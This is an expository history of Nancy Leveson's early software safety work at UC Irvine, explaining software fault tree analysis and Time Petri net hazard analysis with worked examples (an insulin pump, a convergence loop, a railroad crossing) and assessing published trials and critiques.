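# Nancy Leveson's early software safety research: software fault trees and Petri nets

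## Software safety as a separate problem, 1981 to 1983

Software safety is the part of software engineering that deals with programs whose behavior can contribute to an accident. It took shape in the 1980s, as computers moved into direct control of aircraft, reactors, weapons and medical equipment. Taylor (2018), in *A History of Software Engineering in ICS at UC Irvine*, credits his former colleague Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, with founding the subfield. Leveson and her students developed two analysis methods there. Software fault tree analysis starts from a dangerous output and works backward through the program to determine whether the code could produce it. The other method uses Petri nets, a kind of diagram of conditions and events, to work backward through a model of the whole system, including its timing and failures.

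Leveson joined Irvine in 1981, in her first faculty post. About a week later, as she recalled in MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, a safety engineer at Hughes Aircraft phoned to ask for help with a new torpedo that had 15 microprocessors. His team had no idea what to do about the software. Leveson told him that she knew nothing about safety or torpedoes, and that it sounded like a reliability problem. He answered that it was a safety problem, not a reliability problem, and that nobody else would help. She told this story thirty years later, so the wording may not be exact, but *Building safe software* (Leveson, 1986) does list Hughes among those that co-funded the research.

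In the first report, *Applying existing safety design techniques to software safety*, Thomas and Leveson (1981) looked to the methods that engineers already had for other kinds of system. Jeffrey Thomas later helped write the group's first program for drawing fault trees. Peter Harvey's master's thesis, *Fault-Tree Analysis of Software*, followed in January 1982. Four years later, the *Software fault tree analysis tool user's manual* (Rolandelli, Shimeall and colleagues, 1986) still referred newcomers to it for an introduction.

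### Why the existing tools fell short

System safety, the Hughes engineer's field, came out of the American missile programs. *Software System Safety* (Layton, 1980), a Naval Postgraduate School report, traces its rules from a 1962 Air Force document for the Minuteman missile to a 1969 military standard, MIL-STD-882. Engineers in this field list the hazards of a design while it is still on paper, judge how likely and how serious each one is, and change the design to remove or control them.

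This suited electromechanical machinery, and Leveson explained why in the same interview. Engineers could test simple devices exhaustively and remove the design errors before anyone used them. The remaining failures came from parts breaking, which happens more or less at random and at rates that engineers can estimate, and a spare part offers good protection against them. Software does not wear out. Its faults are design errors present from the start, so a second copy of a program contains the same faults.

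Buyers still wrote their requirements in the terms they knew. Leveson reported in 1986 that safety-critical systems often had to meet failure probabilities as low as one in a billion over a short period of operation. She translated requirements of this kind as roughly one failure in a thousand years, but if the period is an hour, the strictest would allow only one failure in about 114,000 years. Software engineers could neither guarantee such figures nor run a program long enough to measure them, and the evidence Leveson cited indicated that real software fell short by orders of magnitude.

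Better measurement would have solved only part of the problem. Layton pointed out that the reliability predictions of the time estimated how many errors would remain in a program at delivery, but not what those errors would do, where they would occur or in what phase of a mission. By that measure, a program with one remaining error is more reliable than a program with forty, even if the one error launches a missile and the forty only misalign a printout.

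Testing also had limits. In *Software Safety*, a teaching module for software engineers, Leveson (1987) notes that operating conditions often differ from test conditions, that nobody can guarantee the accuracy of a simulation, and that programmers sometimes write for hardware that does not exist yet. A test also compares a program with its specification, which may itself be wrong. According to the 1986 report, safety engineers who studied mishaps involving computers had concluded that poor design foresight and specification errors were the greatest source of trouble. Leveson partly blamed what she called a cubbyhole attitude, in which computer scientists looked after the computer, engineers looked after the machinery, and few people worked on how the two interacted.

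### Safety and reliability

Software safety takes its vocabulary from system safety. A mishap is an unplanned event, or a series of them, that causes death, injury, illness, loss of property or environmental harm. A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to a mishap, given certain conditions in its surroundings. A crossing gate that stays up while a train approaches is a hazard, and whether a mishap follows depends on whether a car is on the track. The distinction is useful because the gate's designer cannot control the drivers but has some control over the gate. Risk combines the likelihood of a hazard with the severity of the harm it could do, so a designer can reduce risk by lowering either one.

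Safety is freedom from mishaps, whether or not the system does its job, and reliability is the probability that it does. Leveson points out in her teaching module that nothing is absolutely safe. In practice, engineers aim for a risk that people will accept.

Reliability does not guarantee safety, and the two can conflict. Leveson's 1986 example was a weapon. For reliability, its designers want it to go off when somebody fires it even if something inside has broken, so they make sure that several things must fail before the weapon does. For safety, they want a single fault to be enough to turn it into a dud. Improving either one makes the other worse, and careful programming can't remove the conflict, so somebody has to decide which matters more.

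The conflict is this sharp because a weapon that does nothing is safe. Many systems have a similar safe state. A failed traffic light, for example, can blink red in all directions, which is poor service but tolerably safe. Other systems have no such state. The X-29, an experimental aircraft of the 1980s, was so unstable that a pilot could not fly it safely without automatic control. Its designers had to provide an analog backup that would keep it flyable long enough to land if the digital computers failed. In such a system, safety depends on the control system continuing to work, so the two goals conflict much less.

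### Starting from the unacceptable outcomes

Leveson's central proposal was that if nobody can prevent every failure, one can at least choose which failures to work on. She and Harvey had published it by 1983, in a paper that treated the "cost" of errors as a new dimension of software reliability, and the 1986 report gives the fuller argument. The consequences of failure in a complex system range from minor annoyance to death. The analyst should therefore begin by naming the unacceptable outcomes, then work backward to prevent them or, failing that, make them as improbable as possible. Taylor sums up the aim as showing that the software at least did nothing drastically wrong, rather than that it did what its designers intended.

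Leveson considered the approach useful if failures differ in their consequences and relatively few of them can lead to catastrophe. The first condition gives analysts a basis for choosing which failures to examine, and the second keeps the analysis from growing as large as the one it was meant to avoid. She presented the backward techniques as a supplement to ordinary reliability work.

The main reason to work backward from a harm is that it leaves fewer cases to examine. Working forward means tracing the effects of each possible failure and each combination of failures. Thirty components that can each be working or broken give more than a billion combinations, even ignoring the order in which they break. Most of those combinations harm nobody, and an analyst who starts from the harm never has to look at them.

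Leveson was not the first to think of applying this to software. Layton's report, finished the year before she arrived at Irvine, describes a "top down" software analysis that begins with a list of the ways a program may end. The list came from Vitro Laboratories and concerns a missile system. The acceptable endings are a successful launch and several kinds of orderly abort, and the hazardous ones include an unauthorized launch, the launch of the wrong missile and an abort without an alert to the operator.

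The last hazardous item on that list is any ending that does not appear among the acceptable ones. This catch-all addresses the most obvious objection to the backward approach, that it cannot deal with a hazard nobody thought to write down. But once everything unforeseen counts as hazardous, the dangerous outcomes are no longer few, so Leveson's second condition fails. In her own version, Leveson keeps the list short and accepts that the analysis depends on whoever draws it up to foresee the hazards.

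### Whether software can be unsafe at all

Some readers will have doubted that software can be unsafe at all. A program has no mass and stores no energy, so only hardware can burn, crush or poison anyone. On this view, perhaps safety should stay with the engineers who build the hardware.

Layton accepted the premise. In his account the only software mishap with any bearing on safety is one that commands a piece of hardware at the wrong time, in the wrong order, in the wrong manner, or when no command should go out at all. He took this as good news, because engineers already knew a great deal about hardware mishaps and could ask of each one whether a software command might bring it about. (He added that doing this for every known hardware mishap would take far too much time and money.)

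Leveson also accepted that computers are not inherently unsafe, as she wrote in 1986, and she explained in her 1987 module that software is unsafe only when it operates within a hazardous system. But she rejected the conclusion. If the danger lies in the combination, someone has to analyze the combination, and looking at either the software or the hardware in isolation will be of limited use. She held that most accidents begin at the interfaces between subsystems, and in later work she gave growing weight to accidents in which no component fails.

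Her reply seems right, and one of her own examples helps show why. A software emergency destruct facility once blew up 72 French weather balloons by accident. Calling that a hardware accident would be accurate but wouldn't help anyone prevent the next one. Software was also replacing hardware safety devices, such as the interlock that cuts the current when someone opens the door of a high-voltage cabinet. If the program that replaces the interlock lacks an equivalent check, the protection is gone.

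Nobody can find the dangerous parts of a program by reading the program alone. A statement that sets a variable to 40 may be harmless if the variable controls a printer but lethal if it controls an insulin pump. The analyst needs a way to trace a possible harm back to the code, and Leveson's group took one from system safety.

### The hardware fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works back to its possible causes. Bell Laboratories developed the underlying logic tree, according to Layton, and Boeing adapted it to trace faults in the Minuteman missile. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued its *Fault Tree Handbook* in 1981, two years after the accident at Three Mile Island. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) calls that book the leading source on how to do the analysis.

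Two kinds of gate join an event to its causes. Below an AND gate, all the causes must be present for the event to occur. Below an OR gate, one is enough. Layton's worked example is a motor circuit in which a switch starts a timer, the timer energizes a relay, and the relay sends power to the motor. The unwanted event is an overheated wire. That takes excessive current and power left on for too long, both together, so the top gate is an AND. Excessive current in turn takes a short in the motor and a fuse that fails to open, which is another AND. Power stays on too long if the relay contacts stick closed or if something keeps the relay coil energized, and here the gate is an OR. The whole tree comes down to one line:

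overheated wire = (motor short AND fuse fails) AND (contacts stick OR coil stays energized)

Suppose, for illustration, that the four basic events are independent and each has a probability of one in a thousand. An AND gate multiplies probabilities, and an OR gate roughly adds them when they are small. The result is 1/1000 × 1/1000 × 2/1000, or two in a billion. Engineers could therefore reach such low probabilities with ordinary parts.

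If a program replaces the timer and decides when to cut the power, whether the coil stays energized may depend on whether the program contains a design error that these particular conditions trigger, and such an error has no failure rate to enter in the tree. Leveson judged in 1986 that calculating probabilities through the tree did not seem appropriate for software. The tree is still useful without the numbers because it shows which combinations of events are sufficient to cause the harm and where a design change would prevent them. In the motor circuit, for example, a fuse holder that does not accept an oversized fuse removes one way the wire could overheat.

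Her own example of a fault tree that includes a computer, from the same 1986 report, is a hospital patient-monitoring system. The top event is that a patient receives the wrong treatment. The analyst assumes this has happened and looks for its immediate causes. The system may have wrongly reported that vital signs exceeded their limits, leading staff to treat a problem that did not exist. Or a real problem may have gone uncorrected because the computer failed to raise the alarm or the nurse did not respond to it. Either of these last two failures is enough, so they are joined by an OR. If the ward added a second, independent alarm, both alarms would have to fail to leave the nurse without a warning, so those two failures would be joined by an AND. The lower levels of the tree include a doctor's wrong setting and a mechanical failure.

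A fault tree shows people, machinery and software in the same diagram. Leveson considered this the method's great advantage, because a software fault may do harm only when a person or device fails at the same time. The weakness she named is that the result depends heavily on how thoroughly the analyst understands the system. The analyst also needs a list of hazards before starting and must draw a separate tree for each one.

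In the hospital tree, the branch that ends with the computer failing to raise the alarm has reached the software. At this boundary the analyst can already write down what the software must not do. Leveson listed five kinds of fault to look for, and in a patient monitor they might take these forms:

- The software never performs a required function: the patient's heart rate collapses and no alarm sounds.
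- It does something that nobody required, or does the right thing under the wrong conditions: the alarm sounds for a patient who is well.
- It gets the timing or the order wrong: the alarm sounds ten minutes late.
- It fails to recognize a hazardous condition: two readings are each within their limits but dangerous in combination, and the program checks them only one at a time.
- It recognizes the condition and responds wrongly: the alarm goes to the wrong ward.

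A hardware engineer would normally end the branch here, with a box for the computer and perhaps a guess at its failure rate. Leveson and Harvey extended the tree into the code.

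## Software fault tree analysis, from 1983 to its later trials

In *Analyzing Software Safety*, Leveson and Harvey (1983) used the name software fault tree analysis (SFTA) for extending a system's fault tree into its program. The analyst treats each statement much as a hardware engineer treats a relay or a fuse, as a part that may have contributed to the failure. The analyst takes a dangerous output from the fault tree, assumes that the program has just produced it, and works out what must have been true immediately before the last statement ran. The analyst then explains that condition in the same way, moving back one statement at a time.

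Take an invented program for an insulin pump, which reads a patient's blood sugar, calculates a dose and caps it at 10 units:

```
read(sugar)
dose := (sugar - 100) / 20
if dose > 10 then dose := 10
pump(dose)
```

Suppose the hazard is a dose above 10. The last statement before the pump command is the "if", which the program can pass through in two ways. If it carried out the assignment, the dose is exactly 10. If it skipped the assignment, the test failed, so the dose was already 10 or less. Both branches contradict the assumption that the dose is above 10, so the program cannot order such a dose.

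Without the "if" statement, the dose exceeds 10 whenever (sugar − 100) / 20 does, which happens when the reading exceeds 300. The reading is an input to the program, so the analyst now has to find out whether a very ill patient or a broken sensor could produce one that high. This branch of the tree continues from there into the hardware and the ward.

Nobody has to reason from scratch at each statement. The method supplies a template for each kind, a ready-made piece of fault tree with blanks to fill in. The main ones in Leveson's 1986 report come to this:

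| Statement | How it can have caused the event |
|---|---|
| Assignment | The expression on the right had a value that makes the event true, so the analyst puts the expression in place of the variable |
| If-then-else | The test was true and the then-part caused the event, or the test was false and the else-part caused it |
| Case | One of the conditions was true and its clause caused the event, or none was true and the else-part caused it |
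| While loop | The test was false at the start and the event was already true, or the loop ran N times and the Nth pass caused it |
| Procedure call | Something inside the procedure caused the event, so the tree continues there |

### The logic behind the templates

The backward reasoning came from formal verification, where computer scientists used it to prove programs correct. Its central idea is the weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition before a statement that guarantees a given condition after it. For an assignment, one finds it by substitution. If E is an expression and P a condition, then

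wp(x := E, P(x)) = P(E)

which is how "dose > 10" turned into "(sugar − 100) / 20 > 10". For an "if" statement with test B, then-part S and else-part T, the weakest precondition is

(B AND wp(S, P)) OR (NOT B AND wp(T, P))

This has the same shape as the if-then-else template, an OR gate above two AND gates.

In SFTA, P is the hazard, whereas in a proof of correctness it is the result that the designers want. NASA's software engineering handbook describes three possible outcomes for the condition at the start of the program. If it reduces to "false", the hazard can never occur, and the analyst has a proof by contradiction. If it reduces to "true", the program is inherently unsafe. Often it reduces to a restriction on the inputs, such as "sugar > 300".

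Leveson argued that this asks for less than a proof of correctness. She divided the states a program can reach into correct ones, incorrect but safe ones, and unsafe ones. A correctness proof has to exclude everything incorrect, while SFTA has to exclude only the unsafe states. Suppose the pump program should have divided by 25. Every uncapped dose is then a quarter too large, and the tree for doses above 10 gives no hint of it. (If a doctor considers that error dangerous, it needs a tree of its own.)

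The analyst can also drop a path as soon as a contradiction appears on it, and a list of unsafe outputs is usually easier to write than a full specification. The US government had already set the safety requirements for its nuclear weapons. The few analyses that existed by 1986 seemed to Leveson to have taken much less work than correctness proofs would have, though they still needed highly skilled people.

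In her division, Leveson assumes that correct states are safe, since designers do not intend mishaps. But NASA correctly notes in its handbook that a system can meet its requirements and still be unsafe. The method still works in that case, because the analyst takes the event at the top of the tree from a list of hazards and traces it back in the same way whether or not the specification permits it.

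### A loop that may run too long

Leveson's worked example is a short Ada program that solves an equation. It applies a function F to a guess X to get a better guess, and repeats this until two successive guesses differ by less than a tolerance, Eps.

```
get(X, Eps)
Err := Eps
I := 0
while Err >= Eps loop
    NewX := F(X)
    Err := abs(X - NewX)
    I := I + 1
    X := NewX
end loop
```

The hazard is that a critical answer does not arrive in time. The analysis converts the time limit into a number of loop passes, Max, and examines how the loop could make all Max passes without finishing.

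The while template offers two possibilities. The counter I may have reached Max before the loop began, but the program has just set I to 0, so this requires 0 ≥ Max. That is a contradiction for any sensible limit, and the branch ends. Otherwise the loop itself made Max passes and the guesses were still too far apart. Writing Fⁿ(X) for F applied n times, this means

|F^(Max−1)(X) − F^Max(X)| ≥ Eps

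Nothing in the program rules this out, so the branch survives and runs out to the inputs.

As an illustration, let F(x) = x/2, X = 8 and Eps = 0.1. The guess changes by 4 on the first pass, then by 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, so the loop needs seven passes. If the deadline allows only five, the hazard occurs, because the fifth change is still 0.25, above the tolerance of 0.1. For this F and Max = 5, the surviving condition simplifies to |X| / 32 ≥ Eps, so with the same tolerance any starting guess of 3.2 or more is dangerous.

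Leveson's remedy is a run-time check that either rejects such inputs or starts a recovery procedure. She also suggests redundant sensors, to stop bad inputs from arriving. For most functions nobody will have a formula as simple as |X| / 32, and then the simplest check is one inside the loop that stops it when I reaches Max. This also covers an Eps of zero, which would otherwise make the loop run forever. The check does not supply the missing answer, so it helps only if the system can do something safe without one. Run-time checks take time, and Leveson thought one of the main uses of the tree was to show which checks were worth having and where to put them.

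### Three origins

Winter (1995), in *Software Fault Tree Analysis of an Automated Control System Device*, credits the method to three nearly simultaneous and independent efforts: those of Leveson and Harvey; J. W. McIntee, who worked with the US Air Force; and J. R. Taylor of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory (not the Irvine historian). Winter dates the method to 1983, but Taylor's report, *Fault tree and cause consequence analysis for control software validation*, came out in January 1982, the same month as Harvey's thesis.

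J. R. Taylor had been automating fault trees for industrial plants. He described each component with "mini fault trees", small rules that gave the causes of each event at its output, and a computer assembled them into a full tree. He then wrote similar rules for program statements, using modified weakest preconditions. A chain of causes could run back from an explosion in the plant to the computer's output registers, through the code to the inputs, and out into the plant again.

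He thought the method's main advantage was that it made software testing part of the plant's functional and failure analysis, so an analyst could study the plant and its control system together. The method also needed no formal specification of the program, because it used the plant model to determine whether an output was dangerous. It could still miss errors if the programmer and the person who modeled the plant misunderstood the plant in the same way.

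### Trials on real programs

The 1983 paper reports a trial on the program that controlled the flight and telemetry of a University of California spacecraft. NASA identifies the craft as FIREWHEEL and puts the program at about 1,200 lines of Intel 8080 assembly language. Leveson and Harvey found a critical failure that substantial testing had missed. According to NASA, an unanticipated hazard in the environment could have caused the loss of the craft.

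No flight could confirm this. MPE's *Firewheel (Feuerrad)* records that the Firewheel satellite and its four sub-satellites, one of them from Berkeley, were lost when an Ariane 1 rocket failed shortly after launch on May 23, 1980. If this is the craft whose software Leveson and Harvey analyzed, as the name suggests, it was lost before Leveson arrived at Irvine, and so before their analysis.

McIntee's trial, which Leveson describes in her 1986 report, examined what would happen if a single bit went wrong in the computer of a weapon's fuze. Using fault trees, he found plausible hardware failures that could arm the weapon too early. The designers then changed the software so that it would detect such a failure and turn the weapon into a dud. Both programs were small, at roughly 1,000 lines, and Leveson wrote that experimental evidence of the method's practicality was lacking.

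A larger trial took place in Canada, on the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. In *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, a University of York doctoral thesis, Pumfrey (1999) calls it the Ontario Hydro study. According to NASA, the software had about 6,000 lines of Pascal and Fortran, and the analysis took three work-months. The analysts found no errors, but they added run-time checks where the trees showed that these would help.

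NASA compares the three work-months with the 30 work-years that full functional verification of the same software took, 120 times as much. But the verification covered everything the software was supposed to do, while the trees covered only the chosen hazards. Finding no errors is also hard to interpret, because the analysts would get the same result whether the code was safe or they had missed something.

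By far the largest figure comes from Winter's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. He studied a missile test arena at China Lake, California, where computer-controlled motors move a heavy-duty calibration sphere on suspended lines. The hazard he analyzed was the sphere hitting the arena. He reported that 74,000 lines of Ada could be "thoroughly analyzed" in under 100 hours, or 740 lines an hour.

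Better tools made this speed possible. The Irvine program that Rolandelli and colleagues documented in 1986 was a drawing editor, in which the user added every node with a mouse and typed its text. Winter had one program that read Ada code and filled in the templates, and another that helped him cut away irrelevant parts of the tree. His adviser was Timothy Shimeall, who had worked on the Irvine editor.

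But Winter had time to analyze only part of the tree, which had more than 5,700 nodes. He followed the paths by which the sphere might keep moving after a measuring line broke. That part held about a fifth of the nodes before he trimmed it. He found no fault there, and noted that hardware guides on the lines would also have had to fail. The thesis therefore shows that software can build a very large fault tree quickly, but not that one person can check 74,000 lines for safety in 100 hours.

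None of these trials had a second team examine the same program for the same number of hours using another method. FIREWHEEL is good evidence that SFTA can find a serious fault that testing has missed, but it doesn't show how often this happens or whether a careful reading of the code would have found the same fault. NASA attributes the method's successes to a change of perspective, since designers reason forward and the analyst reasons backward. That is plausible, but any reviewer new to the program would also bring a different perspective.

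### Loops, timing and size

Pumfrey gives the harshest account of the method in practice. He calls the graphical notation an exceedingly cumbersome way to trace data flow through a program, and prints a tree fragment covering just 12 lines of code. He also reports that the published templates contain errors that would put off anyone trying to learn the method, notably in the rule for a sequence of statements.

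He considers loops a fundamental problem. The template requires a separate subtree for every pass, so a loop that runs a thousand times needs a thousand subtrees. In simple cases the analyst can replace them all with a formula. NASA's example is a loop that lowers B by 1 and raises Z by 10 until B is no longer greater than X. It makes B − X passes, so Z ends above 100 exactly when Z + 10(B − X) > 100 at the start.

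J. R. Taylor's more general answer was mathematical induction. The analyst shows that no dangerous output follows from zero passes through the loop or from one, and then that if n passes are safe, n + 1 are safe too. But finding the proof is often the difficult part. Pumfrey sees no easy way to simplify loops in which two or more variables depend on each other. His objection stands for such loops, and the practical solution is to limit the number of passes, with a run-time check.

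Timing is difficult to represent in a fault tree because the tree is static. J. R. Taylor attached the earliest and latest possible times to each event, which works if analysts know the minimum and maximum running time of each piece of code. Leveson doubted that this method could exclude every timing problem when several tasks share a computer, and she proposed using the trees to decide where to place deadline checks instead. Her group's work on Petri nets was partly an attempt to model timing directly.

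Concurrent tasks also complicate the logic. If they interleave differently from run to run, the same inputs may lead to the hazard in some runs but not others. No starting condition then guarantees the hazard, so its weakest precondition can be "false" even though the hazard can happen. The analyst has to look instead for the weaker condition that makes the hazard possible. *Safety verification of Ada programs using software fault trees* (Leveson, Cha and Shimeall, 1991) extended the templates to concurrency and exceptions (Ada's mechanism for handling errors) and demonstrated them on a traffic-light controller.

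The method's inventors were as cautious as its critics about using it on large programs. J. R. Taylor doubted that anyone could validate a whole practical program with it. He recommended breaking programs into modules and writing a separate program for each safety function. NASA warns that the Canadian rate of work will probably not hold for larger systems. Pumfrey cites Leveson's view that the method is likely to be tractable only if a very small proportion of the code is critical. She argued that a partial tree can still reveal faults and show which modules need protection or more testing. This is reasonable, but a partial tree cannot prove that a program is safe.

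Even with good templates, people still have to choose the hazards. NASA accepts that different analysts may get different results, because each must judge which hazards to analyze and when to stop. In Winter's project, a small group brainstormed six hazards and narrowed them to two, and Winter then continued the analysis of one of them down to the code.

Pumfrey still found a use for SFTA, with some pragmatic simplifications. Unpublished trials at York suggested that it could be valuable for examining old code already in service, where starting from a hazard gives the inspector something definite to look for.

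### Whether the trees add anything

If the templates are weakest preconditions in graphical form, an analyst could do the algebra without the trees. Clarke and McDermid (1993), in *Software fault trees and weakest preconditions*, showed how to express the meaning of software fault trees in a form of weakest precondition. They also proposed a more traditional way of applying fault trees to software, which gives a different algebraic expression. In Pumfrey's reading, the equivalence holds but is less obvious, and takes more work to establish, than Leveson appeared to imply.

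If the computer never fails, the trees seem to add only readability, and Pumfrey would dispute even that. They add more when it can fail, because the usual weakest precondition of an assignment assumes that the computer carries out the assignment. In a fault tree, the analyst can put "a bit flips in memory" under the same OR gate as the program's logic, and McIntee found the early-arming failures by considering events of this kind. The analyst can also extend the tree past the program's inputs to a sensor or a nurse, using symbols that hardware engineers already know.

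### The method in current guidance

NASA devotes a topic in its software engineering handbook to SFTA. It recommends SFTA for systems with relatively few hazardous states. It says that analysts can start at preliminary design, but expects them to use the method mostly on code, preferably before integration and testing. It does not accept SFTA as a substitute for ordinary verification. It cites FIREWHEEL and the Canadian reactor software as examples showing that the method is cost-effective.

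The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial space launches, included a section on SFTA in a guide to software safety for reusable launch and reentry vehicles, with a fault tree for an engine shutdown failure. A later FAA advisory circular on computing systems, *AC 450.141-1* (2020), has a table of common fault tree symbols in an appendix. The appendix also has a sample worksheet for failure modes and effects analysis, which works forward from each possible failure to its consequences.

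## Safety analysis with Petri nets, 1985 to 1987 and after

Analysts need a program, or at least a detailed design, to build a software fault tree, and by then a mistake in the requirements is expensive to correct. Fault trees also represent timing poorly. In *Analyzing Safety and Fault Tolerance Using Time Petri Nets* (1985), Leveson and Janice Stolzy proposed a method for an earlier stage, using a single model of the machinery, the software and the people, with time limits on what each of them does. An analyst could use the model to find how a failure in one part affects the others and to derive, before anyone wrote the software, what it must and must not do. A journal version, *Safety Analysis Using Petri Nets*, followed in 1987.

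### Places, transitions and tokens

Carl Petri devised Petri nets in the early 1960s. Places, drawn as circles, stand for conditions such as "gate up". Transitions, drawn as bars, stand for events such as "lower gate". Arrows run from the conditions an event requires to the event, and from the event to the conditions it produces. A token on a place means that the condition holds. The arrangement of tokens over the whole net, called the marking, represents the state of the system.

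A transition is enabled, meaning that it can fire, when every input place holds at least as many tokens as it has arrows to that transition. Firing removes those tokens and puts new ones on the output places. If μ(p) is the number of tokens on place p, I(p,t) the number of arrows from p to transition t, and O(p,t) the number from t to p, then firing t gives

μ′(p) = μ(p) − I(p,t) + O(p,t)

If several transitions are enabled at once, any of them may fire first. This makes Petri nets suitable for systems in which events overlap or occur in no fixed order.

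The running example in the 1985 paper is a railroad crossing with one train, one gate and a computer. The net has 12 places and seven transitions, which come to this:

| Transition | Takes a token from | Puts a token on |
|---|---|---|
| Signal approach | Train approaching | Train before crossing; approach signal |
| Order gate down | Approach signal; computer's record "up" | Lower command; computer's record "down" |
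| Lower gate | Lower command; gate up | Gate down |
| Enter crossing | Train before crossing | Train in crossing |
| Signal departure | Train in crossing | Train past crossing; departure signal |
| Order gate up | Departure signal; computer's record "down" | Raise command; computer's record "up" |
| Raise gate | Raise command; gate down | Gate up |

At the start, the train is approaching, the gate is up, and the computer's record matches. The hazard is a train in the crossing with the gate up. Nothing in this net makes the train wait, so "enter crossing" can fire as soon as the approach signal has gone out, which puts the system in the hazardous state two steps from the start.

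The obvious way to find out whether the net can reach a hazardous state is to draw its reachability graph, which contains every state reachable from the starting state, and search it for the hazard. The graph for the crossing fits on part of a page, but the graph for a complex system may be too large to build.

### Time limits

Leveson and Stolzy modeled timing with the Time Petri net, which Merlin had introduced in a 1974 doctoral thesis, also at Irvine. Each transition has a minimum and a maximum time. It may fire once it has been enabled continuously for the minimum, and it must fire by the time it has been enabled for the maximum. Firing is instantaneous, so if a gate takes nine seconds to come down, its token stays on "gate up" for all nine. The model therefore errs on the safe side by counting a half-lowered gate as up.

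If every minimum time is zero and every maximum is infinite, the result is an ordinary Petri net. Tighter limits can remove states from the reachability graph but never add any, so the analyst can leave the times out at first. Any hazard that is unreachable without time limits will also be unreachable with them. If a hazard is reachable without them, the analyst can see which limits the design depends on.

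In the crossing, the clock for "enter crossing" starts when the approach signal goes out. Before the train arrives, the computer has to react and the gate has to come down, so the design is safe if

Min(enter crossing) > Max(order gate down) + Max(lower gate)

Suppose, for illustration, that the sensor is 500 meters from the crossing, the computer takes at most 2 seconds to respond, and the gate takes at most 9 seconds to come down, for a total of at most 11. A train at 25 meters per second takes 20 seconds to arrive, which leaves enough time. If the railroad later allows trains at 50 meters per second, they arrive in 10 seconds. That is longer than either the computer or the gate takes, so an engineer who checked each part separately against the train would find nothing wrong. But it is shorter than the 11 seconds they can take together, so the train may enter the crossing while the gate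 is still coming down, even though no part has failed and the program has not changed.

Heitmeyer and Lynch (1994) use a similar condition in *The Generalized Railroad Crossing*, a paper on a problem that researchers used to compare formal methods. They assume that the fastest train takes longer to arrive than the gate takes to close, and they include no separate term for the computer's reaction time.

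A designer can enforce such a limit either by showing that the system cannot violate it or by using a watchdog timer, which detects when the time is about to run out and starts a recovery procedure.

### Working backward to critical states

Leveson and Stolzy's way of avoiding the full graph depends on the critical state, a low-risk state from which one path leads to a high-risk state and another to a low-risk one. Every route from the starting state to a hazard passes through a critical state, unless all routes end in the hazard, in which case the designers have to start again. It is therefore enough to find the critical states and block the wrong turn at each. The procedure is roughly this:

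1. Write down the conditions that make up the hazard and leave all other places blank.
2. Swap the inputs and outputs of every transition. This gives the inverse net, which runs backward. Use it to find the states one step earlier.
3. Discard any earlier state that has already come up, or that breaks a known rule of the system (a gate cannot be up and down at once).
4. If an earlier state is low-risk, look one step forward. If another transition leads from it to a low-risk state, mark it as critical and block the bad transition.
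5. Otherwise, step back again from that state. If the search arrives at the starting state, the hazard is reachable and the design has to change.

One step forward is enough, because if the other path also leads to a hazard, a later round will find and block that path too.

Only two transitions can lead directly to the hazard, a train in the crossing with the gate up. If the transition was "enter crossing", the train was just before the crossing and the gate was still up. This state is critical because the gate could have come down first. If the transition was "raise gate", the train was already in the crossing with the gate down and a raise command waiting. The procedure marks this state as critical too, because the train could have left before the gate went up.

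The designer can keep the train from entering early by adding an interlock, a new place that receives a token when "lower gate" fires and loses it when "enter crossing" fires. The train then cannot enter until the gate has come down. Leveson and Stolzy suggest that on a real railroad this interlock might be a warning signal that the computer controls. Another kind of interlock prevents an event while a condition holds, and could keep the gate from rising while a train is in the crossing.

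But in normal operation no command to raise the gate would be waiting then, because the computer sends it only after the train has left. That state cannot occur unless something fails. The procedure can flag such states because it begins with a partial description, fills in whatever makes each step possible, and does not check whether the system could have got there from its starting state. It also ignores the time limits. These checks would require building much of the graph that the method is supposed to avoid.

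Going backward does not by itself make the search smaller. Leveson and Stolzy warn that if the hazard is unreachable, the backward graph can be larger than the forward one, or even infinite. They wrongly add that this cannot happen if the hazard is reachable. A counterexample is a net with one place, one token and one transition that removes a token, where the hazard is the empty place. The forward graph has only two states, but going backward from the hazard, the inverse transition can add tokens forever. Stopping at critical states keeps the search small, but the 1985 paper has no measurements of how much this reduces the search.

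### Whether extra restrictions do no harm

Leveson and Stolzy accepted the false positives. They argued that eliminating a mishap that would never have happened does no harm, and may help if a failure later makes an unreachable state reachable. For example, a faulty computer could issue a raise command while a train is in the crossing, and the seemingly pointless interlock would then keep the gate down.

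In a footnote to the same paper, Leveson and Stolzy qualify this. They write that giving one event priority over another in all situations may be stricter than necessary, and that this is one reason why safety sometimes conflicts with qualities such as performance. If the approach sensor fails, an interlocked signal may also hold a train indefinitely, which is a nuisance in open country but possibly dangerous in a tunnel. Leveson and Stolzy make the general point when they discuss recovery, writing that under some conditions, doing nothing for a while can be as dangerous as doing the wrong thing.

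A crossing whose gate never goes up is safe by the definition of the hazard but useless to drivers. Heitmeyer and Lynch rule it out with a separate "utility property", which requires the gate to be up when no train is near. So the claim of no harm is true of the hazard under analysis, provided that avoiding some other hazard does not depend on the blocked event. To check this, the analyst has to repeat the analysis for the other hazards after adding an interlock.

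### Adding failures

So far, every part of the modeled system works as its designers intended. To model breakdowns, Leveson and Stolzy added failure transitions, drawn as double bars. They defined a failure as an event and a fault as the condition that results from it. Merlin and Farber had earlier modeled failures in communication systems as tokens that vanished or appeared from nowhere, which suits lost messages. Leveson and Stolzy also wanted to model the resulting fault because its details can matter. For example, the consequences of a broken memory bit depend on whether it is stuck at one or at zero. An extra place can serve as a counter that limits how many times a failure may happen, which keeps the analysis practical.

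A state is faulty if the system can get there only through a failure. With that, they could define three properties exactly:

- A system is **recoverable** from a failure if it always gets back to a legal state within a set time. The number of faulty states must be finite, the system must not be able to stop in one of them or circle among them, and the maximum times along every path back must add up to less than the limit.
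- It is **fault-tolerant** if it is recoverable and every run still contains all the steps of a correct run, in the right order.
- It is **fail-safe** if no run after the failure reaches a high-risk state, even if the system never works again.

A design might tolerate one failure, recover from two and remain fail-safe after three.

With the interlock, the crossing cannot reach the hazardous state as long as everything works. Working backward through the net with failure transitions included, Leveson and Stolzy found three single failures that could each make the hazard reachable again: the driver ignores the warning signal, the gate rises too early, or the computer issues a raise command by mistake. An ordinary fault tree could have shown these three failures under an OR gate, but the net also lets the designer try a remedy and see its other effects.

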